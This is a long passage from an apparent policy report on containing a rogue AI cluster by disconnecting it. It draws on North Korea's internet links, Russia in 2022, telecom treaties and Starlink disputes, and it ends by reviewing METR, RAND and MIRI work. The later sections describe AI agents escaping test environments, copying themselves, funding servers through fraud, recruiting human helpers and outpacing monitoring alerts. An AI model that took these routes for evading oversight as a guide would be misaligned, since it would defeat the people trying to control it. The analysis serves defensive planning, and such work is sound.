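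A faulty routing record caused the March 2025 outage, without any attack. Networks can publish a signed record of which addresses they may announce and in what block sizes. North Korea's first such record allowed only one block of 1,024 addresses, but Star was announcing four blocks of 256. Many international carriers check these records automatically, and within minutes they began rejecting the routes, according to the Internet Society's *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA* (2025). Carriers that didn't check could still reach the country.

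Having two foreign carriers hasn't always kept North Korea online. In June 2025 the routes through China and Russia failed together, and the researcher Junade Ali thought the cause might be internal (RNZ's *North Korea's internet hit by a major outage* (2025)). On another occasion, North Korean websites went offline after the Russian routes failed, even though the Chinese routes still worked, according to NK News' *North Korea could cut itself off from global internet*. Ali's first explanation for that outage was a power shortage.

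The latest outage began at 02:01 UTC on 20 October 2026 and affected over 40 official websites. Madory saw waves of traffic from Vietnam, the Philippines, Venezuela and elsewhere start at the same moment. He had no doubt it was an attack, though his data couldn't identify the attacker (AsiaOne, *North Korean internet was hit by DDoS cyberattack, network monitoring firm says*, 2026). South Korean experts suspected a problem with the electricity supply but didn't rule out an attack (14ymedio, *Un experto atribuye a ciberataques la caída de Internet*, 2026). The simultaneous start of the traffic makes an attack more likely, but a weak power supply could have prolonged the outage.

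### Whether the outages stopped the hackers

One report suggests that losing the connection does hinder the hackers. In September 2017 the Washington Post reported that the American military had been flooding the servers of North Korea's military spy agency with traffic. An American official said some of the agency's hackers had complained that this interfered with their work, so at least some of them depended on the home link that year. The Russian route appeared a day after the Post's report.

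The other outages had no obvious effect. In December 2014 hackers were posting files stolen from South Korea's nuclear power company, and their last post that month came on 23 December, the day North Korea came back online. South Korean investigators blamed North Korea and traced many of the connections to Shenyang, in north-east China. This is consistent with a team that didn't need North Korea's own link, but the hackers already had the files and may have waited for that link to return before posting.

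Two months after Caceres's attacks, hackers stole about $620 million from the online game Axie Infinity, a theft the FBI also attributed to North Korea. Martyn Williams, who studies North Korean technology, had told Wired that anyone going after the country's hackers by taking down its home network was probably targeting the wrong place.

The October 2026 outage happened during the Binance operation. Binance dates the first breach to June, and the theft took place on or about 29 October, roughly eight days after the outage ended. It isn't publicly known whether anyone in Pyongyang had to stop work for a day or two, but the outage didn't prevent the theft.

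All of these outages were short compared with operations that take months. A team can lose 32 hours and carry on, so the outages are little evidence of what a month without the home link would do. Some may also have done more to block outside visitors from North Korean websites than to block people inside the country from reaching the internet abroad.

### Staff, servers and helpers abroad

North Korea posts some of its hackers to other countries. American prosecutors who charged three of them in 2021 said their units had at times worked from China and Russia. One of the three, Park Jin Hyok, had earlier worked for a North Korean front company in Dalian, China. From there he could use Chinese networks, so an outage in Pyongyang wouldn't have affected his connection.

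A larger group does ordinary programming jobs for foreign companies under false identities and sends most of the pay home. In 2024, a UN expert panel published an estimate that about 3,000 of these workers were abroad and another 1,000 were inside North Korea, together earning $250 million to $600 million a year. American agencies say most of those abroad live in China and Russia. Recorded Future (2024) warns that foreign companies may unknowingly be using software these workers wrote.

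The remote workers need helpers in the countries where they claim to live. A stranger recruited Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, with a message on LinkedIn. She kept employers' laptops running in her house so that the workers would seem to be in the United States. According to the US Department of Justice, the scheme reached over 300 American companies and earned more than $17 million. In 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

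The hackers also work through machines abroad, some rented and others used without their owners' knowledge. Trend Micro, a security company, reported in 2025 that North Korean groups were reaching rented servers elsewhere through Russian internet addresses in Khasan, near the North Korean border, and Khabarovsk, several hundred kilometres further north. These addresses are not among Star's 1,024, so closing Star's routes wouldn't have cut them off.

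Using other people's machines also hides the hackers. In 2015 James Comey, then the director of the FBI, said that the Sony hackers had sometimes carelessly connected from addresses that only North Koreans used, which helped the FBI identify them. Star has so few addresses that a company can block them all with one line in its settings, so a group with no other addresses would be blocked from many services.

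### The Binance theft

*FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that hackers took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, which closed for several days. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, which it had already blamed for taking $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025.

The hackers compromised several employees' devices and used fake recruitment interviews, according to Binance's investigation of the campaign. The company had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). The hackers seem to lose little when an attempt fails, and the money from this theft covered all their failed attempts.

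North Korea denies the theft. Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister, called the accusation a "grave political provocation" and said Washington was trying to damage North Korea's image, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026). The FBI's attribution is probably right, since Binance and Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, also blame North Korean hackers. But the public accounts don't establish where the hackers were.

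The thieves had to move the money before anyone could freeze it. Elliptic, another tracing company, counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 accounts, with the funds moving to a new account every 25 seconds. Its co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought a program was making the transfers under human supervision, probably without an AI agent. If each transaction took 500 bytes, all 40,000 would come to 20 megabytes, which one Starlink terminal could upload in eight seconds.

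North Korea may not have been running that program. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, says TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers in exchange for a lump sum or a percentage, and the launderers then bear the risk of losing the money. If that happened here, disconnecting North Korea the next morning would have been too late, because the theft was over and people in another country were moving the proceeds.

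Freezing accounts worked better. The Secret Service said that within minutes of the attack it began working with cryptocurrency companies to identify and freeze funds, and about $3 billion, nearly half the total, was frozen by 2 November. Several platforms said they had no power to block transactions. If an AI were stealing money, having a list of contacts at exchanges ready might limit the damage more than having a plan to cut cables.

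### What a confined cluster would lack

North Korea's record shows that having few internet links at home need not limit the harm a group does when people and machines elsewhere do much of the work. But North Korea has never had to rely on its home links alone, so its record isn't evidence that a group could do the same with only such links.

The 1,000 or so programmers inside the country are probably the closest parallel to a rogue cluster. They do skilled jobs for foreign companies over very few links, and an AI could presumably do the same. But they rely on people abroad to lend an identity, receive a laptop or open a bank account. A cluster without such helpers would have to find them over its own connection before anyone cut that connection.

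In some ways this would be easier for an AI than for North Korea. One message was enough to start recruiting Chapman, and 100,000 agents could send a great many. The AI wouldn't have to train staff or get them across a border. It could also pay launderers a percentage, as North Korea apparently does, and they wouldn't need to know or care who the client was.

A rogue AI would find it harder than North Korea does to control people abroad. Minders watch North Korea's overseas workers, and the state can punish their families at home, so most of them keep working and sending money even when nobody in Pyongyang can reach them. An AI's hired helpers could keep the money once its messages stopped. Unless the AI had copies of itself abroad, it would have nobody there with both the skill and the motive to continue.

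North Korean hackers also have a government that won't arrest them. Foreign police can seize their servers and jail their helpers, but the hackers can start again the next day. A rogue cluster would have the same advantage only if its host government protected it or didn't know it was there.

### Why China and Russia keep the links open

Neither China nor Russia seems to have said publicly why it keeps North Korea connected, so any explanation is a guess based on their interests.

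China and Russia both want good relations with North Korea. China has long worried about instability across the border, and the two countries have recently grown closer. In November 2026 posts about North Korea were disappearing from Chinese social media, probably because censors wanted to protect those ties (Hou, 2026, *North Korea content vanishes from Chinese social media in apparent crackdown*). Russia has received North Korean weapons and troops for its war in Ukraine and has improved the accuracy of North Korean missiles in return (Institute for the Study of War, 2026), which is a much larger favour than providing an internet connection.

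Cutting the links would also achieve little while North Korean hackers can work from Chinese and Russian cities. A UN resolution required all countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019, but China and Russia still host them. Expelling them would probably reduce the hacking more than disconnecting Star would, but it would be harder politically.

The links may also be useful for spying. China Unicom and TransTeleCom can see where North Korea's traffic goes, even when they can't read it. The Register's *Russian telco backs up North Korea's sole Internet link* (2017) adds that cutting North Korea off completely would deny the United States a route for its own attacks. Washington may therefore be less keen to isolate North Korea than its public statements suggest, although *Russia Is North Korea's New Internet Provider* (Detrick, 2017) describes American officials pressing a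 reluctant China that year.

Disconnecting North Korea would require both China and Russia to act, because either country's carrier could keep Star online alone. Whichever country held out would gain influence in Pyongyang at the other's expense. Concern for the public explains little of why North Korea is still connected, since hardly any North Koreans use the internet and a shutdown would hurt far fewer bystanders than the Afghan one did.

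## Russia in 2022: who has the power to disconnect another country

Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine asked for Russia's removal from the systems that organise the internet's names and addresses. It sent requests to ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates domain names, and to RIPE NCC, the Amsterdam organisation that registers internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. Both refused. Two large American carriers chose to stop serving Russian networks, but Russia stayed online.

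### What Ukraine asked for

Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke the top-level domains .ru, .рф and .su and to shut down the root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg, according to CircleID's *Ukrainian Representatives to ICANN Ask for Russia's Domain to Be Revoked*. Root servers direct other computers to where they can look up the names under each top-level domain. Ukraine also asked for help revoking the certificates that let browsers check whether a Russian website is genuine.

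ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that the organisation had no authority to impose sanctions and that its job was to keep politics out of the internet's workings, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* says Ukraine arguably misunderstood what ICANN could do. Marby also argued that Russians needed open internet access to get reliable information about the war.

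Closing the root servers in two cities would have achieved almost nothing, because more than a thousand others around the world hold the same list. ICANN doesn't control the private companies that issue the certificates. Deleting .ru would have done much more, because within about two days, as stored copies expired, most people abroad would have been unable to find .ru websites by name. But the routes would have stayed up, so a computer that already had a server's numerical address could still have reached it.

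Ukraine asked RIPE NCC to withdraw its Russian members' right to use their addresses. RIPE NCC (2022) condemned the violence but replied on 10 March that it could not comply. Its board had already resolved that wars and political disputes should not affect the means to communicate, including address registration.

Each carrier decides which BGP announcements to accept, so deleting the registrations would not have disconnected Russia by itself. To make carriers reject the routes automatically, RIPE NCC would have had to declare in published, signed records that no network may announce those addresses. A faulty record had a similar effect on North Korea in 2025, though some carriers didn't check it.

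A rogue cluster would lose little if its country's top-level domain disappeared, since it could contact foreign servers by IP address or use a .com name. Losing its own IP addresses would be a bigger problem, but it could rent others or share its carrier's.

### Cogent and Lumen leave

Cogent, an American backbone carrier, began disconnecting its Russian customers at 5 p.m. GMT on 4 March. Lumen announced on 7 March that it would act too, according to Madory in *Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia*.

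According to a report collected by the Social Science Research Council, Lumen said it feared "state action" and wanted to protect its network, and called its business services in Russia "extremely small". Yet Lumen was the largest foreign transit provider to Russia. Krebs on Security (2022) lists Rostelecom, TransTeleCom and all three major mobile carriers among its customers. Both descriptions could be accurate if the contracts carried a lot of traffic but brought in little money. Madory wrote that no backbone carrier had previously disconnected its customers in a country of Russia's size.

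Rostelecom had other carriers to turn to. After Cogent left, it could still use Vodafone, Telecom Italia Sparkle, Arelion and, for a few more days, Lumen, according to Converge Digest's *Kentik* (2022). LACNIC's *How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?* counts how many direct links to Russian networks three of the big carriers gained and lost between 1 February and 19 March:

| Carrier | Links added | Links removed | Net change |
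|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arelion | 6 | 13 | −7 |
| Lumen | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| Cogent | 0 | 8 | −8 |

Only Cogent's figures suggest that it was leaving Russia. Arelion lost more links than either carrier that had announced a withdrawal, so part of the change was probably ordinary turnover. The table counts connections, not traffic. More links may also have been cut later, since LACNIC notes that transit contracts usually last a year.

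The London Internet Exchange, where hundreds of networks swap traffic directly, suspended Rostelecom and MegaFon that month. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the effect of this suspension alone. A network that loses an exchange can usually send the same traffic through a carrier it pays, though this is slower or more expensive.

Internet Society (2022) points out that a Russian network has fewer paths abroad after losing a carrier, whether the carrier left voluntarily or under orders. Governments generally did not order a disconnection. In April 2022 the US Treasury issued a licence that exempted most internet communications with Russia from its sanctions.

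A single data centre would have far fewer alternative connections than Russia had. If it bought its connection from two carriers, both could end their contracts within days, or within minutes if they thought the danger justified it. But a third carrier might take the business unless somebody had warned it. Outsiders would also have to contact the companies that supply the data centre directly. If it buys from a local carrier, Lumen can disconnect it only by discarding traffic for its addresses or by dropping the local carrier altogether.

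### What the treaties permit

A government has the clearest legal right to cut connections on its own territory. Two articles of the ITU's constitution, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, cover this right.

Article 34 lets a state, acting in accordance with its national law, cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, to public order or to decency. This suits an order against one data centre, because the state can cut off particular communications without affecting the rest.

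Article 35 lets a state suspend its international service, either entirely or only for certain routes or kinds of traffic. It covers outgoing, incoming and transit traffic. The state must immediately notify all other members through ITU's Secretary-General, but it doesn't need their consent. The shutdowns in Egypt, Iran and Afghanistan were all suspensions of this kind, although governments seem to rarely send the notice. The rule goes back to the telegraph convention of 1875, and Britain used it to suspend foreign telegrams at the start of the First World War.

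Neither article lets one state give orders to another's carriers, but the words "in transit" give neighbours a lot of power. A country that carries a landlocked neighbour's data traffic to the coast can suspend it and only has to send a notice. The law of the sea gives landlocked states a right of transit to the coast, but only for people, baggage, goods and means of transport, not for data.

Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, the UN Security Council can compel countries to impose a "complete or partial interruption" of economic relations with another country and of rail, sea, air, postal, telegraphic, radio and other means of communication. "Other means of communication" easily covers the internet. The council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Nine of its 15 members must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members can veto the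 decision.

The UN Security Council has used Article 41 of the UN Charter for many trade embargoes, and in 1992 it cut off air travel to and from Libya. It appears never to have ordered a country's internet disconnected. Russia would have vetoed any order to disconnect it in 2022. A rogue AI might be an easier case, since the council called the 2014 Ebola outbreak a threat to peace even though no state had caused it. A permanent member could still veto an order if the cluster were in an ally's territory, or if it suspected that the claim of a rogue AI was a pretext.

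Carriers and satellite companies act under their contracts, their licences and the laws of the countries where they are based, and need none of these powers.

### Cutting a cable by force

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats damage to cables mainly as a crime by ships and people. Article 113 requires every state to make it an offence for its ships, or people under its jurisdiction, to break a cable beneath the high seas wilfully or through culpable negligence. It exempts people who were trying to save their lives or their ships and had taken all necessary precautions. Article 58 extends these rules to the exclusive economic zone, which reaches up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Within 12 nautical miles, the coastal state has sovereignty and can apply its own law.

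Beyond that limit, enforcement depends mostly on the country where the ship is registered. The tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor across cables in the Gulf of Finland in December 2024, and Finland seized the ship and charged three of its officers. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case, ruling that Finland had no jurisdiction because the damage had happened outside Finnish waters.

The convention doesn't explicitly forbid states from cutting cables. But all states have the right to lay them, and a deliberate cut in peacetime would violate the rights of whoever was using the cable. A cut inside another country's territorial waters would also violate its sovereignty and might count as a use of force, which the UN Charter forbids except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may claim self-defence against a group that the host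 government is unwilling or unable to stop, and the same dispute would arise over a rogue AI.

Navies have been cutting cables in wartime for over a century. The 1884 convention on submarine cables exempts countries at war from its rules. In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the US Navy cut a British company's cable between Manila and Hong Kong. An international tribunal rejected the company's claim for compensation in 1923. In August 1914, a British ship cut Germany's cables within hours of the declaration of war.

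Governments may now be less willing to accept such losses. According to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran hails ITU resolution on wartime damage to telecommunications infrastructure* (2026), Iran proposed a resolution on wartime damage to civilian telecommunications at ITU's 2026 conference in Qatar, and its communications minister thinks the resolution will help Iran seek compensation. Governments at the conference also agreed to strengthen submarine, land and satellite networks, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

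### Starlink in Iran and in Uganda

Formally, a host government has as much control over satellite service as over its gateway. ITU's Radio Regulations require a government licence for every transmitting station, and ITU's Resolution 22 allows a satellite terminal to transmit from a country only with that country's authorisation. The government that registered the satellite system with ITU must enforce this "to the extent practicable" and must help when another government reports a breach. Norway registered most of Starlink's system, and the United States registered parts of it.

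Iran has been trying to use these rules since 2023. It showed that a terminal inside the country could reach the internet abroad, and Starlink disabled the terminals that Iran identified but left others working. Norway and the United States said that checking every terminal's location wasn't feasible. But according to the records of ITU's Radio Regulations Board, people in Iran saw a warning in English and Persian when they connected, which the board reasonably took as a sign that the system was already checking their location.

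According to de Selding in *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran*, the American and Norwegian regulators also suggested that the Iranian government might be using the terminals itself. That seems less far-fetched since the Washington Post's story about Iran's armed forces, but government use wouldn't excuse leaving the terminals on.

The board ruled that Starlink had to act even if Iran had not found the terminals first. In 2025 Norway replied that it would not force the company to comply without an explicit rule. The board found Norway in breach in March 2026. That summer Iran asked again for Starlink's frequencies to be suspended, and the board repeated that it had no power to do so, according to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). Neither Norway nor the United States had sent a reply. The board will report the problem to the World Radiocommunication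 Conference in 2027, where governments can change the rules.

On 4 October 2026 Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador, Paal Bjornestad, and demanded "effective and immediate" action on Starlink. Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026) reports that Iran also accused the United States and Israel of abusing Starlink to interfere in the country.

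Uganda's communications regulator complained on 1 January 2026 that Starlink was operating without a licence. In a letter dated 2 January, the company said it had used a "new service restriction tool" to make sure no terminal stayed active in the country, according to SoftPower News' *Starlink disables satellite internet terminals in Uganda after government complaint*. Eleven days later, just before an election, Uganda also suspended internet access through its ordinary carriers.

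SpaceX faced much the same complaint in Uganda and Iran, so technology can't explain the different outcomes. The company had a commercial reason to please Uganda, where it might want a licence. The American government had no obvious reason to object in Uganda's case, but it wanted the terminals in Iran to be on.

These rules would be even less useful to other countries worried about a rogue cluster, because Resolution 22 protects the host country's right to refuse a service. If the host had licensed Starlink and wanted the cluster online, a foreign government would have no grounds for a complaint at the ITU and would have to persuade SpaceX or the US government instead.

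### A cluster in Lesotho or Vanuatu

Suppose investigators find a rogue cluster in Lesotho, which is landlocked, or in Vanuatu, whose only international cable runs to Fiji. The table shows who could disconnect it and how quickly. The speeds are rough estimates, except for Starlink's response in Uganda.

| Who acts | Lesotho | Vanuatu | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host government | Orders local carriers to disconnect the site | Orders local carriers to disconnect the site | Under an hour once it agrees |
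| Country along the route | South Africa, on every land link | Fiji, at the far end of the cable | Hours, or longer if a court intervenes |
| Foreign carriers | Discard traffic for the cluster's addresses | Discard traffic for the cluster's addresses | Minutes to days |
| Satellite operators | Disable terminals near the site | Disable terminals near the site | About a day in Uganda |
| UN Security Council | Orders all members to act | Orders all members to act | Days at best |
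| A foreign navy | Has no cable to cut | Cuts the cable at sea | Days, with weeks of repairs |

In Lesotho, the government and its carriers could act fastest. If they refused, South Africa could stop all traffic leaving by land with one order under Article 35, because it surrounds the country. It could instead ask its carriers to drop only the cluster's addresses. South Africa might hesitate, since Lesotho supplies much of the Johannesburg area's water and could retaliate. A South African court might also delay the order if a carrier or customer challenged it.

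Fiji could disconnect nearly everyone in Vanuatu by switching off equipment in Suva, the Fijian capital, where the cable lands. Vanuatu's government couldn't prevent this, but Fiji would be reluctant to do it to a Pacific neighbour. It would more likely ask carriers to discard the cluster's traffic. This works only while the carriers know which addresses the cluster is using, and a hostile host could keep giving it new ones. Fiji would then have to choose between disconnecting Vanuatu and letting some of the cluster's traffic through. If Fiji refused to act, carriers further along the route could still discard the traffic, though traffic from the cable can leave Fiji by more than one route.

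A satellite operator could keep a cluster online in either country after everyone else had disconnected it. Several companies now sell satellite service, so a cluster with dishes from two of them would stay online until both had cut it off. Thailand's cuts to the scam compounds failed for much the same reason. Uganda's sequence is a better model for containment, because the government had the satellite terminals disabled before it cut service from the ordinary carriers.

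The host government has the most ways to obstruct a disconnection. It can hide the site, supply new addresses, license another satellite company or insist that no rogue AI exists, but it can't force foreign companies to keep carrying the traffic. South Africa or Fiji could also obstruct by waiting for more evidence, because an AI copying itself abroad might need only a few hours.

### The human-rights objection

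Human-rights lawyers object to internet shutdowns mainly because they punish everyone for the acts of a few. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict it only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. UN human-rights officials concluded in 2022 that shutdowns very rarely pass this test. In 2020 a West African regional court ruled that Togo had violated freedom of expression by cutting the internet during protests in 2017.

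Shutdowns also endanger lives and incomes. People can't call ambulances, receive wages or find out whether relatives are safe. Uganda's two largest carriers lost roughly $6.4 million to $6.7 million in data revenue in January 2026, according to Internet Society's *Internet access suspended during elections*, and their customers presumably lost much more.

Disconnecting a single site avoids most of this. Cutting off a data centre that runs a rogue AI leaves the public online, and stopping an AI from harming people is a far better reason for a shutdown than stopping students from cheating in exams. If the site holds nothing else, the cut probably restricts nobody's freedom of expression. Even if the data centre has some innocent customers, the cut affects perhaps thousands of people rather than a whole population, and they could move their websites elsewhere.

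I think this reply succeeds when investigators know where the cluster is. It is much weaker when they don't, because the government may have to cut off a city or a country while it searches. A short national shutdown might still be justified if the AI were about to kill many people. Officials would have to show that nothing narrower would work, and would probably have to decide on incomplete evidence.

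The other difficulty is trust, because a government could call an opposition newspaper's servers a rogue AI, and few outsiders could quickly prove it wrong. Uganda's authorities had publicly said they wouldn't block the internet during the election. They then suspended it from 13 to 18 January 2026, and a later block on social media lasted more than 165 days, according to Internet Society's *Internet services blocked in Uganda January 2026* (2026).

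A law for such emergencies could reduce this risk by requiring each order to name the site and expire after a few days, and by requiring a judge to review the evidence soon after the cut. Reviewing it beforehand would be safer for the public but could give the AI time to copy itself abroad. A mistaken cut to one building is fairly easy to reverse and compensate for, so it seems reasonable to let officials disconnect a building before the review, but to demand much stronger evidence before they disconnect a country.

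## Rogue AI scenarios: disconnecting one cluster or the whole internet

Much of the discussion about disconnecting a rogue AI goes back to a 2024 post from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes asked what would happen if AI agents could pay for their own computers and run on them with nobody in charge.

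The scenario starts when a capable model leaves its developer's control through theft, an open release or its own actions. Copies of the model earn money, for example by e-mail fraud, and buy chips to run more copies. They spread over many small hidden sites so that the authorities can't easily shut them all down. Clymer and colleagues found no decisive barrier to this, which doesn't mean it will happen.

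By a rough estimate, each agent would need to earn only about $4 a day to keep its server running. An eight-chip server could run about 100 agents and would cost $384 a day if AI chips rent for $2 an hour each. If the agents could double their hardware every month, they would grow from one server to 1,000 in about ten months. But competition from legal AI services would lower what they could earn from honest work. Police already struggle to stop human scammers, so it might be easier to stop the agents from renting chips than from running scams. That would mean checking everyone who rents even one eight-chip server.

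A large cluster at one site is easier to find and cut off than METR's hidden network, but such a network could start there.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, models in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got past the controls that isolated them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

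On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The same day, OpenAI warned in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the next major change in October.

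OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's current precautions. Research models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its own models try to break through the barriers around them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output stops if the central system goes down.

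A 10 Gbps link can carry about 44 gigabytes in 35 seconds, under 3 per cent of Kimi K3, so such a quick halt could stop a model of that size from copying itself. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. OpenAI aims to raise an alert about suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and a full copy of Kimi K3 could leave over the same link in 21 minutes. The automatic pause therefore probably matters more than the quick halt.

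EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments. The incidents make the start of METR's scenario much more believable, but they provide little evidence about the rest, because none of these accounts describes an agent that went on to rent its own computers and stay online.

A rogue AI may be more likely to appear in a developer's own data centre than in a remote country. In May 2026 METR found that AI models could start "minimal rogue deployments", which are small unauthorised operations, inside all four companies it studied, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. A developer can disconnect its own machines without asking a government. Submarine cables and gateways matter more if the AI has already copied itself to a host that won't cooperate, or if someone has stolen it.

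### Shutting down the whole internet

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a much worse situation, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice. One option is to shut down the internet so that the AI's copies can't multiply or coordinate.

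Vermeer thinks nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if the Tier 1 carriers, the backbone networks that can reach all of it without paying another carrier, withdrew all their routes at once. But the American government would need to control almost all of these carriers at the same time, and most are probably based outside the United States. The carriers would also have to act quickly, and other networks' monitoring systems might automatically reverse or filter the change. Even then, the plan would fail if the AI could set up fast routes through smaller carriers and private networks, which Vermeer thinks a highly capable AI might easily do.

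The five regional address registries offer another way to disrupt routing, because carriers could use the registries' signed records to decide which routes to trust. But the stricter security system that would give the registries this power is rare. In a 2022 survey of network operators, which was not a representative sample, only 15 per cent had reviewed or tested early versions of it. RIPE NCC, one of the five registries, refused to act against Russia that year.

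Vermeer thinks disabling the domain name system looks more feasible. Of the twelve organisations that run its root servers, nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. To disable the system, the United States would have to shut down all the root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Other computers also store the root servers' answers, so most lookups would fail only after about a day.

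The bigger problem, as with Ukraine's request to delete .ru, is that an AI could use numerical addresses instead of domain names. Vermeer calls the name system "a solution to a human problem". Disabling it might therefore harm the people fighting the AI more than it harms the AI.

The remaining option is to disconnect the internet exchanges and the landing points of submarine cables. The Internet Society counts over 1,500 exchanges, and disconnecting them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every country. A few exchanges matter far more than the rest, so Vermeer thinks closing the largest 10 to 20 and disabling important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But large companies also connect their networks privately, and domestic networks and satellites would keep working. He expects that even closing every exchange would slow the internet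 but not stop it.

A much slower internet would hinder an AI's attempts to copy itself more than its other actions. The 100,000 agents in the example need only 160 Mbps for all their text, so they could keep sending instructions over connections too slow to move their weights quickly.

Vermeer concludes that a shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. People would still have to remove every copy and organise this without the internet. He thinks specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue AI, or use up the computing power it needs, are more likely to work than the other options he considers. But nobody has built them, and they could get out of control too.

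He deliberately excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so his pessimism leaves open whether people could contain a single cluster. He also considers setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, and estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. He writes that if the targets are known, other options, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, would probably be better.

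Most of the obstacles he describes come from the size of the internet. One data centre may have two carriers and a few satellite dishes, and disconnecting those doesn't require control of the internet's backbone. But at any scale, containing an AI is different from eradicating it.

### An exercise with rogue AI agents

RAND also tested how officials might respond to a rogue AI, in an exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Vermeer is one of the report's four authors, so it isn't fully independent of his paper. RAND ran the exercise four times in 2025, with different people each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each group spent two hours playing the senior members of the US National Security Council.

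The exercise began with a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It targeted vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. The agents had spread around the world, were taking over factories, and didn't communicate with anyone.

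During the first half, the participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | What participants wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, if possible with China in it |
| Rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

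The United States couldn't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess about who was responsible could have ruined the response. Participants in all four runs wanted a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI, set up before any crisis. They also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

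Participants doubted that the government could carry out a targeted shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to coordinate with the companies that ran them, and they wanted a plan ready in advance. Participants in one run pointed out that the AI might have compromised the communications they would need to organise a response.

The organisers told participants that they were dealing with a rogue AI, so the exercise doesn't show how long it would take to identify one. No one tried to disconnect a real data centre either. The AI in the scenario had already spread across the world, a much harder case than one cluster, and many participants thought an effective response to it might be nearly impossible.

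### What MIRI's researchers propose

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) discuss emergency shutdown in an appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. They think an AI that runs only in data centres would be technically fairly simple to shut down, but that this may be impossible once an AI has spread widely to personal computers.

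Their emergency measures start with finding the hardware a rogue AI is using, for example through its internet address. Identity checks on customers who rent computing power, use online financial services or hire freelancers online would make it harder for the AI to spread. Public campaigns could ask people not to work for a rogue AI. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains should have safeguards so that one failure doesn't cause many others.

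As last resorts, they suggest research into shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area, and powerful cyber weapons. They don't list an internet shutdown. The identity checks would be more useful against a single cluster, because they could stop it from renting servers abroad or buying a second satellite subscription. But North Korea's remote workers have found people to lend them identities, and an AI might do the same.

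### Five steps to contain one cluster

To contain a cluster, people have to detect it, attribute harm to it, decide to cut it off, cut every link and keep them all cut. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success and the chances were independent, all five would succeed about a third of the time. In practice the chances are linked, because every step is easier with a cooperative host government than with a hostile one. Containment might therefore work well in some countries and hardly at all in others.

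### Detect it

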